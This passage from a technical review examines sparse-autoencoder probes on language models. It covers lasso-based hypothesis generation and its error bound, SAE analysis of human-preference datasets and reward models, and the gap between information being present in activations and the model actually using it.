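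The standard is strict enough that even a latent that followed reasoning most of the time could fail, since the search could stop after three counterexamples of each kind. The same language model also produced the evidence and judged each latent. Ma and colleagues accept that reasoning may be spread over many latents, which a test of single latents can't rule out. Still, a probe on these latents could separate worked solutions from ordinary text very well, and an explanation that gave "reasoning" as the main reason would be wrong about most of the latents.

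### When the weights are the product

Some researchers fit a sparse probe to learn from its weights rather than to use its predictions. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) use a lasso to find out what makes people click on a headline or what distinguishes Republican speeches from Democratic ones. They train an SAE on numerical representations of the texts, use the lasso to select the latents that predict the outcome, and have a language model describe each one. Each description, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked", is a hypothesis about what predicts the outcome.

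The latent is only a means of finding the description, so Movva and colleagues worked out how much can be lost between the two. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts that have a property and texts that don't, for an outcome between 0 and 1. They prove that

|S(description) − S(latent)| ≤ (1 − m) / q

Here m is either how often the latent is active when the description applies or how often the description applies when the latent is active, whichever is lower. q is the share of texts without the property, again taking the lower of the two values. Suppose S is 0.20 for a latent and q is 0.95. If m is 0.95, the limit is about 0.05, so the description must have an S of at least about 0.15. If m is 0.75, the limit is 0.26, so the description might have no relation to the outcome.

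They then checked the descriptions. On three real datasets, 45 of their 60 hypotheses were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any of three other methods. The other 15 show that a non-zero lasso weight does not guarantee a significant hypothesis. But some of the lasso's faults do not make a hypothesis false. For example, if the lasso keeps only one of two similar latents, the hypothesis from that latent can still be true, although the list is incomplete.

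Later studies build on this method. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) makes the selection depend on background variables supplied by the researcher, so it can still find a pattern that holds in only one group of texts. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) adds formal tests of many hypotheses at once. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs have a mixed record because they are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. The poor results of SAE probes fit this view, since all 113 tasks started with a known label.

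#### What people prefer in a chatbot's answers

Companies train chatbots on records of which of two answers people preferred. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for the preferences in seven such datasets. They trained a small SAE on the difference between the two answers, with 32 latents and about four active for each pair. Then they fitted a separate logistic regression for each latent, with the difference in length as the only other variable. Each latent's weight is therefore much closer to a simple association than it would be in a joint regression, and other latents can't reverse its sign.

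On LMArena, a site where users vote between chatbots, an answer that refuses the request is 31 percentage points less likely to win. In another dataset, emphasizing sustainability lowers an answer's chance of winning by 34 points.

The study checks its explanations more thoroughly than most:

- A second language model applied each description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers dropped latents whose values did not correlate significantly with its answers.
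- All the latents together achieved 67% of a black-box model's improvement over chance in predicting preferences.
- Some annotators had written down why they chose an answer. In 60.4% of cases, a language model judged that their explanation matched at least one of the four active latents, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive ones.
- Three outside researchers rated all 47 of the significant latents they saw as interpretable and 41 as helpful.

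The third check comes closest to testing whether the latents capture people's actual reasons. Explanations match by accident 33.3% of the time, so the evidence is the 27-point gap above that rate. Movva and colleagues say in a footnote that they can't be sure the features cause people's choices, but that a model trained on the data could learn them even if they don't. They supported the second point by relabelling harmful examples that the refusal latent had flagged. The resulting model's safety score rose by 37% with no loss in general performance.

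#### Reward models

A reward model learns from such preferences to score any answer, and developers use the scores to train a chatbot. With a linear head on SAE latents, the score is a sum of contributions, so in principle a developer can see why an answer scored well. These explanations have been checked less thoroughly. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) has GPT-4o describe each latent from texts that activate it and presents examples, such as a latent for ethical considerations. It sorts latents into positive and negative ones by how their activity correlates with human preferences. A latent's correlation can differ in sign from its weight in the head, and the reward is computed from the weights.

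*SparseRM* (2025) looks up existing descriptions for the top ten latents of a model that judges truthfulness. Four of the descriptions fit the task, including "WRONG, untrue remarks" and "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling". The paper concludes that the language model has developed internal mechanisms for judgment. Four fitting descriptions out of ten are weak support for that conclusion, and a description can't show how the language model uses a latent.

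### Present in the model or used by it

A probe shows that information about a label is present in the activations, but not that the language model uses it. For many of the 113 tasks, the model makes no decision about the label that a probe could explain. For example, when Gemma is given the name of a basketball court, it predicts the next token without being asked whether the court is in Manhattan. The features the probe uses to answer "Manhattan" therefore don't explain any decision Gemma made.

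Where the model does make a decision, the probe's weights and the model's use of the latents are separate quantities. Setting latent j to zero removes zⱼdⱼ from the activations, where zⱼ is the latent's value and dⱼ its direction. If o is some output of the model, such as its score for the answer "yes", and g is the gradient of o with respect to the activations, the output changes by approximately

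Δo ≈ −zⱼ (g · dⱼ)

The probe's weight wⱼ does not appear in this formula. A latent can have the largest weight in the probe and a g · dⱼ of zero. Removing it would then ruin the probe but leave the model's answer unchanged. Finding out whether a latent affects the answer requires intervening in the model.

Several recent studies do intervene, but to answer different questions. Gerasimov and colleagues replaced GPT-2's activations with SAE reconstructions that left out some latents, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. Removing stable latents worsened prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. A probe's weight on an unstable latent is therefore more likely to refer to something that has little effect on the model's predictions. But they removed latents at random within each group, so the result doesn't show how much the latents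 that a probe would select affect prediction.

Ghosh and colleagues ran two standard tests that are closer to this. One removes a few latents related to an unwanted concept, such as gender in a classifier of professions, and checks whether the classifier stops relying on it. The other removes latents associated with one class and checks whether classification gets worse only for that class. Results on the second test hardly depended on how much data the SAE was trained on, and results on the first varied without a clear trend. Both tests measure the effect on classifiers that read the model's activations. They show that the latents carry the information the classifiers need, but not whether the language model's own answers depend on it.

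Ma and colleagues measured the model's answers while amplifying latents rather than removing them. They took the three latents with the largest difference between reasoning and ordinary text in one layer of Gemma-3-12B and added twice each latent's maximum value along its direction. Accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 26.7% to 20.0% and 10.0% for two of the latents and stayed the same for the third. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. Guessing among GPQA's four options would give 25%, so the two lowest scores suggest that the amplification was strong enough to disrupt the model's answers in general. The experiment gives no evidence that these latents improve reasoning, but it doesn't rule out that the model uses them at their normal values.

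A direct test would use a task that the language model itself performs, such as answering whether a sentence is grammatical. Researchers would fit a sparse probe to the model's answers instead of the dataset's labels, remove the selected latents one at a time, and compare each change in the model's answer with the latent's contribution to the probe. As a control, they would also remove other equally active latents to measure how much of the change comes from disturbing the activations in general.
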